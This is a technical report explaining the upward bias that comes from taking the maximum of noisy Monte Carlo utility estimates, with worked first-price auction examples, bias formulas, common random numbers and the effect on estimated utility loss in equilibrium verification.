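# Upward bias from maximising over noisy Monte Carlo utility estimates

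## Best responses, utility loss and Monte Carlo estimates

Maximisation bias is the expected amount by which the highest of several noisy estimates exceeds the highest true value. It arises when someone estimates the values of several options by simulation, picks the option with the highest estimate, and uses that same estimate as the option's value. In computational game theory, researchers compute strategies numerically and check them by estimating how much a player could gain by switching to a different strategy. Maximisation bias can inflate this estimate, making a good strategy look worse than it is and a player who already does as well as possible appear able to improve.

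### Games with private signals

Auctions are a standard example of a Bayesian game. In such a game, each player receives a private signal and then chooses an action without seeing the others' actions. The signals are drawn from a probability distribution that all the players know. A utility function gives each player's payoff from all the signals and actions. In the simplest auctions, the signal is the bidder's value for the item and the action is a bid. The winner's utility is its value minus the price, and a loser's utility is zero.

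A strategy is a rule that assigns an action to every signal the player might receive. "Bid half of what the item is worth to you" is a strategy, while "bid 0.40" is an action. A strategy profile contains one strategy for each player.

*Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* (Pieroth and Sandholm, 2024) distinguishes the ex ante stage, when a player knows only the distribution of signals, from the ex interim stage, when it has also seen its own signal but not the others'. Ex interim utility is the expected utility of an action given the player's signal, averaged over the other players' possible signals and the actions their strategies prescribe for those signals. Ex ante utility also averages over the player's own signal, so it measures a whole strategy instead of a single action.

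### Best response and utility loss

Hold the strategies of the other players fixed. A best response is a strategy that gives the remaining player the highest expected utility against them. The player's utility loss is the best-response utility minus the utility of the strategy it actually plays. Writing U(v, b) for the ex interim utility of action b at signal v, the ex interim loss is

loss(v, b) = sup U(v, b′) − U(v, b),

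where the supremum "sup" runs over all actions b′ open to the player. Bosshard, Bünz and colleagues (2018), in *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification*, describe this quantity as the utility that a bidder leaves "on the table". It is the same number as the largest gain from deviating, and it can never be negative, because carrying on as before is always one of the options.

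The formula uses a supremum rather than a maximum because an auction may have no best bid. Suppose a bidder knows that the highest rival bid is x. It would like to bid just above x, but for any such bid, a slightly lower one still wins and costs less. As the bid falls towards x, the utility approaches an upper limit without reaching it, and the supremum is that limit.

A Nash equilibrium (a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, when players have private signals) is a profile in which every player's utility loss is zero. In an approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, no player's loss exceeds a stated small number ε. Both definitions have an ex ante and an ex interim version. The ex interim version is stricter because it limits the loss at every signal, while the ex ante version limits only the average. For example, a bidder with a utility loss of 0.1 on one per cent of its signals and zero on the rest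 has an ex ante loss of only 0.001, but it could still gain 0.1 by changing its bid at any of those signals. However, *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions* (2021) notes that an exact ex ante equilibrium also meets the ex interim condition, except possibly on a set of signals with probability zero.

### Why researchers measure the loss

An exact equilibrium is not guaranteed to exist in every auction, and where one does exist there is often no formula for it. However, every strategy profile is an ε-equilibrium for some ε. Bosshard and colleagues therefore look for a profile with as small an ε as possible, which is a well-defined problem even where finding an exact equilibrium may not be.

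The candidate profiles usually come from an iterative procedure. In *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026), a solver visits the bidders in turn and moves each one's bids towards its best response to the others' current bids. Such procedures often converge in practice, but this one has no general guarantee of convergence in first-price auctions, so the profile it stops at must be checked. Bosshard and colleagues do this in a separate stage. Their algorithm first searches for a promising profile, using numerical shortcuts where they help, and then verifies that profile against the full range of alternatives.

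Utility loss is suitable here because it can be computed from the game and the profile under test, without knowing the equilibrium. Measuring how far the computed bids lie from the equilibrium bids requires knowing the equilibrium in advance, and a game may have several. Utility loss is zero for every player exactly when the profile is an equilibrium, and a player whose loss is tiny has little incentive to change strategy. Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues (2026), in *Nash without Numbers*, say that researchers most often judge approximate equilibria by this measure, and *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) treats it as the standard metric.

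The two papers define "exploitability" differently. Gemp and colleagues define it as the largest loss of any player, while *Approximate exploitability* (2020) defines it as the average loss across players and calls the sum of the losses NashConv. If one of two players has a loss of 0.02 and the other has none, the exploitability is 0.02 by the first definition and 0.01 by the second.

Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2023), in *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests*, warn that strategies with a low utility loss could still lie arbitrarily far from the equilibrium strategies. When they have an exact solution to compare with, they therefore also report the distance between bid functions. When they don't, they have only the loss, which they must estimate.

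### Why the loss is usually an estimate

Pieroth and Sandholm name two obstacles to computing the loss exactly. First, even for one signal and one bid, expected utility is an integral over everything the other players might know and do, and in most auctions of practical interest this integral has no known closed form. Second, the search for a best response has to cover a continuum of bids at a given signal or, ex ante, an infinite-dimensional space of functions from signals to bids.

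More computing power helps only to a limited extent. Pieroth and colleagues cite a 2014 result by Cai and Papadimitriou that verifying even an approximate equilibrium, with a constant error allowed, is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case. Exact calculation can also be infeasible in games with finitely many actions. Calculating exploitability exactly requires traversing the whole game tree, and *Approximate exploitability* puts the number of decision points in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker at about 10¹⁶⁰.

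Researchers usually address the second obstacle by searching a finite grid of strategies, which introduces its own error. They address the first by using simulation.

### Monte Carlo estimates

A Monte Carlo estimate replaces an expectation with an average over simulated plays. To estimate the ex interim utility of a particular bid, a program draws random signals for the opponents, converts them into bids using the opponents' strategies, works out who wins, and records the bidder's utility. It does this N times and takes the mean. To estimate ex ante utility, the program also draws a new signal for the bidder each time.

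Let μ be the true expected utility of the bid and σ the standard deviation of the utility from a single simulated play. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Error Estimates for the Monte Carlo Method* derives the two properties that matter here. Each simulated utility has expectation μ, so the sum of N of them has expectation Nμ, and dividing by N gives μ again. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased: its expected error is zero. The second property concerns the spread. When the plays are independent their variances add up, so the variance of the mean is Nσ²/N² = σ²/N, and its square root,

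standard error = σ/√N,

is the typical size of the error. The square root makes precision expensive. Cutting the standard error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many simulations.

For large N the error is roughly normal, and the true mean lies within two standard errors of the estimate about 95 per cent of the time. In practice μ and σ are both unknown, so analysts estimate σ from the same simulated plays. This adds uncertainty, which can be significant when the sample is small.

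An estimate is unbiased if its average over many repetitions equals μ, though any single run can land well above or below μ. This property applies to one fixed option, a bid that the analyst chose before looking at the simulations. The highest of several unbiased estimates is not an unbiased estimate of the highest true utility.

### A first-price auction with an exact solution

A game with a known correct answer helps show how large the errors are. The simplest is a first-price auction with two bidders. Both submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. The bidders' values are independent and uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and both bidders care only about expected profit. Pieroth and Sandholm use an auction of this kind to explain their estimator, and Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham work out the auction's equilibrium in a few lines in *Bidding in First-Price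 Auctions*.

Suppose that the opponent always bids half its value, and consider a bidder with value v who bids b. The opponent's value is w, so its bid is w/2, and the first bidder wins when w/2 is below b, that is, when w is below 2b. Because w is uniform, this happens with probability 2b as long as b is no more than 1/2. Winning brings a profit of v − b and losing brings nothing. Expected utility is therefore

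U(v, b) = 2b(v − b).

Bids above 1/2 need no separate search. The opponent never bids more than 1/2, so a higher bid only raises the price of a certain win.

The derivative of U with respect to b is 2v − 4b, which is zero at b = v/2. Rearranging the formula shows the same thing and also what a mistake costs:

2b(v − b) = v²/2 − 2(b − v/2)².

The last term is zero at b = v/2 and negative everywhere else, so the best bid is v/2, which gives an expected utility of v²/2. A bid at or below 1/2 that differs from the best bid by d reduces expected utility by 2d², so small mistakes lose very little.

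The table below gives the figures for a bidder with value 0.8. The last column is the standard error of a Monte Carlo estimate from 100 simulated opponents. A single play yields v − b with probability 2b and zero otherwise, so its standard deviation σ is (v − b) times the square root of 2b(1 − 2b), and the standard error is σ/10.

| Bid | Chance of winning | Profit if it wins | Expected utility | Utility loss | Standard error, N = 100 |
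|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.029 |
| 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.024 |
| 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 + 0.02 | 0 |

The bid of 0.50 always wins, so every simulated play gives the same profit and the estimate has a standard error of zero. Near the best bid, noise easily exceeds the differences between bids. The expected profit from bidding 0.45 is only 0.005 lower than from bidding 0.40, while the estimate for 0.40 has a standard error about three times as large as that difference.

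Levin, in *Notes on the Revenue Equivalence Theorem*, gets the same v²/2 by noting that a bidder who bids v/2 wins with probability v and gains v/2 from winning. Averaging v²/2 over the bidder's own value, from 0 to 1, gives an ex ante utility of 1/6, or about 0.167, for each bidder when both bid half their value. If the bidder's value is also drawn at random, the standard deviation of a single play is √5/12, or about 0.186. An estimate from 100 plays therefore has a standard error of about 0.019, which is about 11 per cent of the ex ante utility. With 10,000 plays, the standard error falls to about 1 per cent of that utility.

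The game is symmetric, so the same calculation applies to the opponent, and the two strategies form an exact equilibrium. Bidding v/2 is a best response at every value v, so its true utility loss is zero, both ex interim and ex ante. Any positive loss estimated by simulation here is error.

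## Why the maximum of unbiased estimates is too high on average

Suppose that a program estimates the utilities of K options, for example K different bids at the same signal. Write μₖ for the true expected utility of option k and Xₖ for its Monte Carlo estimate. Every estimate is unbiased, so the expectation of Xₖ is μₖ. Number the options so that option 1 is truly the best. The analyst doesn't know which one that is, but its estimate X₁ is somewhere on the list, and the highest number on the list cannot be lower than X₁:

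max Xₖ ≥ X₁.

Now take expectations. The right-hand side becomes μ₁, because option 1 is a fixed option with an unbiased estimate. So

E[max Xₖ] ≥ μ₁,

and the highest estimate is, on average, at least as high as the best true utility. The argument uses nothing except unbiasedness. The errors can have any distribution, they can be larger for some options than for others, and they can depend on one another.

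When the best option's estimate is too low, another option may have a higher estimate, which limits how far the maximum can fall. There is no similar limit on how far the maximum can rise when the best option's estimate is too high, or when a rival's is too high by enough to overtake it. Downward errors therefore only partly offset upward ones, and the maximum is too high on average.

*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) shows that the bias is zero exactly when every truly best option has the highest estimate with probability one. If there is a single best option, no other option's estimate may ever exceed its estimate. If two options tie for best, their estimates must agree in every simulation. In the first-price auction, bids of 0.50 and 0.60 both win every time, so a bidder with value 0.8 gets estimates of exactly 0.30 and 0.20, and the higher one is correct. Adding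 a bid of 0.40 introduces bias, because its noisy estimate sometimes falls below 0.30 and the bid of 0.50 then has the highest estimate. Normal errors have no upper limit, so if they are independent, there is always some chance that another option's estimate exceeds that of a best option, and the bias is strictly positive.

The result is also a case of Jensen's inequality, which *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses to derive it. By this inequality, the average value of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average, and the maximum of several numbers is a convex function of them. With two options, the graph of the maximum is two planes that meet in a crease where the estimates are equal. The bias comes from noise that crosses the crease, because as long as the noise stays on one side, the maximum is the estimate of one fixed option, and its errors cancel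 on average.

Researchers in several fields have found this bias independently, and van Hasselt lists examples from economics, decision analysis, machine learning and reinforcement learning. In one example, Varma and Simon tried many settings of a classifier on an artificial problem where the true error rate was 50 per cent. The lowest estimated error rate among the settings was 41.7 per cent.

### The size of the bias when the options are equally good

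Let all K options have the same true utility μ, and let their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation s. For a Monte Carlo estimate, s is the standard error σ/√N. The highest estimate is then μ plus s times the largest of K standard normal variables, so the bias is

s × (expected maximum of K standard normals).

*Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the expected maximum as an integral, which a computer can evaluate numerically:

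K ∫ x Φ(x)ᴷ⁻¹ φ(x) dx.

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The maximum lies near x when one of the K variables lies near x and the other K − 1 lie below it, which explains the factors in the formula. For K = 2 the integral equals 1/√π, or about 0.56.

| Number of options K | Expected maximum, in units of s | Upper bound √(2 ln K) |
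|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |

In the auction, a bidder with value 0.8 can expect a utility of at most 0.32, and estimates from 100 simulated opponents have standard errors of roughly 0.02. With ten equally good options and errors of that size, the highest estimate would be about 0.031 too high on average, almost a tenth of the bidder's true utility. The highest estimate is rarely too low, because it falls below μ only if all K estimates do. That has probability 1/2ᴷ, which is less than one in a thousand for ten options.

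The bias grows slowly with the number of options. The first ten contribute 1.54 standard errors, and the next ninety add less than one more. The last column of the table gives a simple upper bound with this slow growth built in, and its proof takes only a few steps. For any positive number θ, the largest of the errors e₁, …, e_K is at most (1/θ) ln Σ exp(θeₖ), because the sum includes the largest term. Taking expectations, and moving the expectation inside the logarithm by Jensen's inequality, can only increase the right-hand side. For a normal error, the expectation of exp(θeₖ) is exp(θ²s²/2), so

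E[max eₖ] ≤ (ln K)/θ + θs²/2.

Choosing θ = √(2 ln K)/s makes the right-hand side as small as possible, and it then equals s√(2 ln K).

This proof does not require independent errors, as Nobel (2023) points out in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, so the bound also covers simulations that reuse the same random draws for several options. However, the bound is loose when there are few options. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, warn against using √(2 ln K) as an approximation when K is small, because for four options it gives 1.67 instead of the correct 1.03.

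If the errors aren't normal, the bias can be much larger. Van Hasselt quotes an upper bound by Aven that depends only on the variances of the estimates. When all K variances equal s², the bound is s√(K − 1), which is 3s for ten options. The bias can reach this bound if the errors depend on each other in an extreme way. In each simulation, one option chosen at random gets a large positive error, and all the others get the same small negative error, sized so that every option's error averages zero. The option with the positive error then always has the highest estimate.

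### How gaps between the options reduce it

Real options usually differ in value. Take two options, let the first be better by Δ, and rewrite the maximum as

max(X₁, X₂) = X₁ + max(X₂ − X₁, 0).

The first term has expectation μ₁, so the bias is the expectation of the second. This is the average margin by which the worse option overtakes the better one, counted as zero whenever it doesn't. If X₂ − X₁ is normal, with mean −Δ and standard deviation τ, the bias is

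τφ(Δ/τ) − ΔΦ(−Δ/τ).

When there is no gap (Δ = 0), the second term is zero and the bias is τφ(0), or about 0.40τ. If the two errors are independent with standard deviation s, then τ = √2 s and the bias is 0.56s, as in the table. When the gap is as large as the noise in the comparison (Δ = τ), the bias is 0.24τ − 0.16τ = 0.08τ, a fifth of its value at Δ = 0. At Δ = 2τ, it is below 0.01τ.

With more than two options, unequal true utilities likewise cannot make the bias worse than a tie would with the same errors, as de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) show in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*. Starting from a tie, lowering the true utility of every option but one cannot raise the highest estimate. The best true utility does not change, so the excess over it shrinks or stays the same.

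A search for a best response tends to come close to that case. In the auction, bids near the best one differ in true utility by less than the noise in their estimates, and a fine grid includes many such bids. Bids far from the best one contribute much less to the bias, because they would need an improbably large error to have the highest estimate.

### Correlation and common random numbers

The standard deviation τ in the two-option formula belongs to the difference between the estimates, so it depends on how their errors move together. If the errors have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation ρ,

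τ² = s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂.

Positive correlation between the two errors makes τ smaller. If they are always identical, τ is zero, the better option always gets the higher estimate, and the bias disappears, even though both estimates may be badly wrong.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, illustrate this with two equally good options. Each option's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, and the higher estimate overshoots by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors are perfectly correlated, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the average error is zero. Smith and Winkler expect positive correlation to be common in practice. For instance, competing plans for developing one oil field may all rely on the same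 estimate of how much oil it contains.

Hu and Tang extend the idea to K options by splitting each error into a part that all the options share and a part specific to each option. A shared error moves all the estimates, and therefore their maximum, by the same amount without changing the ranking. Since it averages zero, it adds no bias. Only the specific part is multiplied by the expected maximum of K normals. For equally good options whose errors all have correlation ρ, the bias is therefore √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. A correlation of 0.5 removes about 30 per cent of the bias, and 0.99 removes 90 per cent.

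Common random numbers are a way to create this kind of correlation deliberately. The program draws one set of opponents and chance events and evaluates every candidate action against it. In the auction, bids of 0.40 and 0.45 both win against an opponent whose value is below 0.8 and both lose against one whose value is above 0.9. Their outcomes differ only when the opponent's value is between 0.8 and 0.9. With separate simulations, one bid may look better because its simulations drew weaker opponents by chance, and common random numbers prevent this.

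The following table compares the true best bid of 0.40 with one alternative bid at a time, again for a bidder with value 0.8 and 100 simulated opponents. The biases come from the two-option formula.

| Rival bid | Gap Δ | τ, separate opponents | Bias, separate opponents | τ, common opponents | Bias, common opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.0200 | 0.029 | 0.0043 | 0.019 | 0.0015 |
| 0.41 | 0.0002 | 0.022 | 0.0086 | 0.006 | 0.0021 |
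| 0.45 | 0.0050 | 0.019 | 0.0054 | 0.012 | 0.0027 |
| 0.50 | 0.0200 | 0.016 | 0.0008 | 0.016 | 0.0008 |

Common opponents leave some bias in every row, but they halve it for the bid of 0.45. They cut it by about three quarters for the nearly identical bid of 0.41, because the two bids can get different results only against an opponent with a value between 0.80 and 0.82. They make no difference for the bid of 0.50, which always wins, so its estimate has no noise.

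Common random numbers help here because a weak opponent raises the payoff of every bid that can win. In other games, an opponent's move that favours one action may hurt another. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Against any set of simulated opponents, a player's average payoff from heads is the negative of the average payoff from tails. If the opponent is equally likely to show heads or tails, both actions are worth zero, and estimates made with the same simulated opponents have a correlation of −1. The bias is then about 0.80s, compared with 0.56s for separate simulations.

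Hu and Tang tested their version of the theory on language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the program scored all of them on the same small set of test questions and kept the best if it beat the current version. The error specific to each version made up roughly 44 to 60 per cent of the error variance, so sharing the questions removed between a quarter and a third of the bias. Hu and Tang then compared the measured gains with gains on 600 questions that had not been used to choose the versions. Over 72 accepted first-round changes, the measured gain was too high by an average of 9.1 percentage points with 16 test questions and 3.2 points with 64. The predicted figures were 9.0 and 3.8. The predictions were close only on average. On one task with 16 questions, the measured gain was too high by 12.9 points, compared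 with a predicted 7.0. The predictions also include the effect of discarding any winner that failed to beat the current version. This filter produces an upward bias even with a single candidate, because a bad change passes it only when its error is large and positive.

### The optimizer's curse

So far the yardstick has been the best true utility. A person who acts on the estimate might care about something else, namely how well the chosen option will actually turn out. Let c be the option with the highest estimate. Berman and colleagues separate three quantities:

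- the excess over the best true utility, X_c − μ₁;
- the excess over the chosen option's own true utility, X_c − μ_c;
- the regret, μ₁ − μ_c, which is the utility lost by failing to choose the best option.

The second excess equals the first plus the regret. Regret is never negative, so the second excess is at least as large as the first. Maximisation bias is the expectation of the first excess, which is the one that matters for utility loss because utility loss is defined in terms of the best response itself.

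Smith and Winkler call the expectation of the second excess the optimizer's curse. Decision analysts usually estimate the value of each alternative, recommend the one with the highest estimate, and report that estimate as what the client can expect. Smith and Winkler define the true value as what an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would find. An estimate might come from a $50,000 consulting study when working out the true value would cost millions. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the client should expect to be disappointed on average. Smith and Winkler propose correcting for this by adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods.

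The optimizer's curse is the maximisation bias plus the expected regret. For two options with normal errors, the expected regret is ΔΦ(−Δ/τ), which cancels the term subtracted in the bias formula and leaves τφ(Δ/τ). Suppose the bidder chooses between bids of 0.40 and 0.45 using separate simulated opponents for each. It picks the worse bid about 40 per cent of the time and gives up 0.005 each time, so its average regret is 0.002. The maximisation bias was 0.0054, so the bidder should expect its chosen bid to earn about 0.0054 + 0.002 = 0.0074 less than the estimate.

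When all the options are equally good, no choice can cause regret, and the two shortfalls are equal. Smith and Winkler's first examples use this setting. When every alternative is worth zero and the errors are standard normal, the expected disappointment is 0.85 with three alternatives, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

They then spread the true values of three alternatives out to −Δ, 0 and Δ, but the figures they published for this case were wrong. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), they traced the mistake to their simulation model and replaced the numbers. For Δ = 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54, where the original paper had 0.22. The old figures still appear in later work, such as Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). To within about 0.01, the old figures match the maximisation bias, which is the expected excess of the highest estimate over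 the best true value.

| Separation Δ | Probability of choosing the best | Excess over the chosen option (corrected figures) | Excess over the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The gap between the last two columns is the expected regret. Moving the alternatives' true values further apart reduces both shortfalls, but the disappointment shrinks much more slowly. At a separation of two standard deviations, the highest estimate exceeds the best true value by 0.05 on average, but exceeds the true value of the chosen alternative by 0.21.

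*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post by a co-author of a 2007 paper on the same bias, stresses that choosing the highest estimate may be a perfectly good decision and that the fault lies in the value reported for it. The 2007 paper covers decision trees in which a person first learns which of several situations applies and then chooses between two options. To value the whole tree, an analyst has to estimate the value of the best option in each situation and average these values. Averaging over many situations doesn't cancel the bias, because the expected error in each is zero or positive. A bidder who learns its signal and then picks a bid faces the same kind of problem.

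### The winner's curse in auctions

Writers, including Berman and colleagues and Hu and Tang, often call the same statistical effect the "winner's curse". In auction theory the term has an older and narrower meaning, which Thaler (1988) traces to a 1971 description by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. Suppose several oil companies bid for drilling rights worth the same amount to all of them. None knows that amount, but each has its own unbiased estimate. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner is likely to be the one that overestimated the most.

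*Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope in which the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made part of the profit that theory predicted.

The winner's curse is arithmetically similar to the optimizer's curse, since in both cases selection picks out a high error. But in an auction the estimates belong to different bidders, and each can protect itself by working out what the item would be worth if its own estimate were the highest, and lowering its bid accordingly. How far to lower the bid depends on the other bidders' strategies. The optimizer's curse can arise with a single analyst who has several noisy estimates. The auction used as the running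 example in this report has no winner's curse, because each bidder knows exactly what the item is worth to it. All the bias calculated above comes from the simulations.

### How the excess builds up during a simulation

De la Pena and colleagues analyse the bias one observation at a time. They consider K options evaluated on a shared sequence of observations, as with common random numbers, and first assume that all the options have the same true mean. If we subtract that mean from every score and keep a running total for each option, every total has expectation zero, and the expected value of the highest total is entirely selection bias.

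Suppose that the totals currently stand at u₁, …, u_K and that the next observation will add Y₁, …, Y_K. The selection premium at that point is

E[max(uₖ + Yₖ)] − max uₖ.

The premium measures the advantage of choosing after the next observation instead of committing to the current leader now. It is never negative. It is largest when all the totals are level, and zero when the leader is too far ahead for one observation to change the order. Each observation raises the expected highest total by the average premium at that step, so the average premiums over all n steps add up to the bias of the highest total.

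With normal scores, the expected highest total after n observations is √n times the expected highest total after one. The nth observation therefore adds √n − √(n − 1) times as much to this expectation as the first. That factor is 0.41 for the second observation, 0.24 for the fifth, 0.16 for the tenth, and below 0.10 from the 26th onwards. It does not depend on the number of options or the correlation between them.

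For other distributions with finite variance, the square-root growth holds approximately in long simulations, so the first fraction α of the observations contributes about √α of the final excess. The first quarter contributes about half. With 10,000 observations, the first √n = 100 contribute only about a tenth. De la Pena and colleagues' description of the bias as building up mainly during the first √n observations, after which a leader has emerged, is therefore inconsistent with their own formula. Between equally good options, the lead can keep changing and the excess keeps growing.

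The law also concerns totals, whereas a Monte Carlo estimate is an average. From 100 to 10,000 observations, the excess in the highest total grows tenfold, but the number of observations grows a hundredfold, so the highest average ends up only a tenth as far above the truth.

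## How the bias inflates the estimated gain from deviating

A program that estimates a player's utility loss by simulation computes

estimated gain = max Xₖ − Y,

where the Xₖ are the estimated utilities of the candidate actions, and the baseline Y is the estimated utility of the current action. The baseline is unbiased, because it concerns one fixed action, while the maximum is too high on average by the maximisation bias, B. If the candidates include a best response, taking expectations gives

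E[estimated gain] = true gain + B.

Subtracting the current action's estimated utility removes none of the bias. The program did not choose that action for its high estimate, so the estimate is not too high on average and cannot offset the bias in the maximum.

The subtraction also makes the bias a larger share of the estimate. In the running auction example, a bidder with value 0.8 has a best-response utility of 0.32. When the candidate bids were 0.40 and 0.45, each tested against 100 separate simulated opponents, the bias was 0.0054, less than 2 per cent of that utility. But a bidder who already bids 0.40 has nothing to gain from deviating, so the same 0.0054 makes up the entire estimated gain.

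### Shared and separate baseline samples

The baseline can come from the same simulations used to compare the candidates or from a fresh set. Pieroth and Sandholm use the same simulations. For each sampled opponent bid, their estimator computes how much more a candidate bid would have earned than the current bid, then averages these differences over the sample. The estimated gain is the highest average on a grid of candidate bids.

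If the current bid is on the grid, the estimated gain can never be negative, because the current bid's difference from itself is zero in every simulated play and so the highest average is at least zero. At an exact equilibrium the true gain is zero, so each run gives either the correct answer or a positive number. With the bids of 0.40 and 0.45, the better bid has the higher estimate in about 60 per cent of runs, and the estimated gain is then exactly zero. In the other 40 per cent it is positive, averaging about 0.014, and no negative estimates offset these errors.

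Suppose that the program estimates the baseline from a third set of 100 opponents. The estimated gain is then negative whenever the baseline exceeds both candidates' estimates, which happens in about 40 per cent of runs. Its average is still 0.0054, because the new baseline has the same expectation as the old one and the negative results offset larger positive ones. A separate baseline therefore changes the spread of the estimated gain but not its bias. By contrast, reusing simulated opponents across the candidates reduces B, in this case to 0.0027.

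A negative estimate is visibly wrong, since a true utility loss cannot be below zero. For example, the multi-stage verifier of Pieroth and colleagues estimated an average loss of −0.0016 in one four-stage auction. The verifier uses a separate baseline sample, and a coarse strategy grid also pulled the estimate down. Even a shared sample can give a negative estimate if the grid omits the current bid. If a bidder bids 0.40 and the grid contains only 0.30 and 0.50, for instance, both alternatives may truly earn 0.02 less than the current bid.

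### A separate maximum in every signal cell

The calculations so far concern a bidder with one known value. To search for a whole best-response strategy, a program usually divides the range of signals into signal cells, which are small ranges in which the strategy always takes the same action. The program picks the action with the highest estimated utility in each cell, and the average of these maxima is the estimated ex ante utility of the best response.

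Suppose that there are G equally likely cells and N simulations in all. Each simulation draws the player's own signal as well as the opponents' signals, so it provides information about only one cell, and each cell receives about N/G simulations. If σ is the standard deviation of a single simulated play, the standard error within a cell is σ/√(N/G), or σ√(G/N). With K equally good actions per cell and independent normal errors, the bias in each cell is

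c × σ√(G/N),

where c is the expected maximum of K standard normal variables, for example 1.54 for ten actions. Averaging over the cells leaves this bias unchanged.

The bias depends on the number of simulations per cell, which can be small even when the total is large. The next table uses ten candidate actions and σ = 0.1, roughly the average standard deviation of a single play in the running auction when the bidder bids half its value.

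| Simulations N | Signal cells G | Simulations per cell | Bias | Bias as a share of the true utility, 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.015 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.049 | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.015 | 9% |

The last row uses a hundred times as many simulations as the second but shows no less bias, because the number of cells has also grown a hundredfold. The figures overstate the bias in the actual auction, where the candidate bids differ in true utility and can share simulated opponents. The bias also falls faster than the inverse square root of the sample size once the samples are large enough to distinguish the candidates, but it still depends on the number of simulations in each cell rather than the total.

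Unlike the bias, random errors partly cancel across cells, so the average over all cells is precise even when each cell's estimate is poor. In the second row, the random error of the estimated gain is only about 0.002, while the bias is 0.015. Repeated runs would therefore give similar estimates, all too high. If an analyst accepted a profile as an approximate equilibrium only when the estimated gain was below ε = 0.01, they would reject an exact equilibrium almost every time.

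Counting whole strategies leads to the same scaling. With K actions in each of G cells there are Kᴳ strategies, which for ten actions and 100 cells is 10¹⁰⁰. The estimated utility of any one of them has a standard error of about σ/√N, since all N simulations contribute to it. The upper bound on the bias from the previous section, √(2 ln K) standard errors for K options, becomes

(σ/√N) × √(2 ln Kᴳ) = σ√(G/N) × √(2 ln K).

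The number of strategies grows exponentially with the number of cells, but the logarithm reduces this to a factor of G under the square root.

*QSIM* (2026) applies the same bound to teams of learning agents. A team of n agents with K actions each has Kⁿ joint actions, so the bound is √n times as large as for one agent. For five agents with ten actions each, the bound is 4.8 times the standard deviation of the noise in a joint action's estimate, compared with 2.1 times for a single agent.

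The simulations don't always have to be split across cells. In the running auction, the bidder's own value carries no information about the opponent's, so every cell can use the same simulated opponents and draw on N simulations instead of N/G. This doesn't work when the signals are related, as when two oil companies each test the same field. A company with an optimistic test result should expect its rival to have one too, so it needs simulations in which its own result was similar. In Pieroth and Sandholm's error bounds, part of the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of samples in the cell when signals are related, and with the square root of the full N when they are independent.

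### One simulated opponent per value

In the extreme case, the program runs a single simulation per cell. Suppose each cell is so narrow that it contains essentially one value v, and the program draws one opponent for it. The opponent bids half its own value w, as in equilibrium, so the program's only sample is a bid of w/2.

Against this one observation, the best bid is just above w/2, provided that w/2 is below v. The supremum of the profit is then v − w/2. If w/2 is above v, the bidder does best to lose and gets nothing. The estimated best-response utility at value v is therefore the average of v − w/2 over the opponents that are worth beating:

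- if v is at most 1/2, these are the opponents with w below 2v, and the average is v²;
- if v is above 1/2, every opponent is worth beating, and the average is v − 1/4.

At v = 0.8 this gives 0.55, while the true best-response utility is 0.32. Averaging over the bidder's own value gives

∫₀^½ v² dv + ∫_½¹ (v − ¼) dv = 1/24 + 1/4 = 7/24.

The true ex ante utility of a best response is 1/6, or 4/24, and an unbiased baseline has the same expectation. The estimated gain is therefore 3/24 = 1/8 on average, although the bidder is playing an exact equilibrium strategy and can gain nothing. By this estimate, switching strategy would raise the bidder's utility by 75 per cent. Adding simulations does not change this average if the program adds cells at the same rate, so a million simulations spread over a million values still give 1/8.

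The strategy behind this estimate is worse than the one the bidder already uses. It bids just above one randomly drawn opponent bid, or stays out if that bid is above the bidder's value. Against a new opponent it earns 11/96 on average, or about 0.115, compared with 0.167 for bidding half its value.

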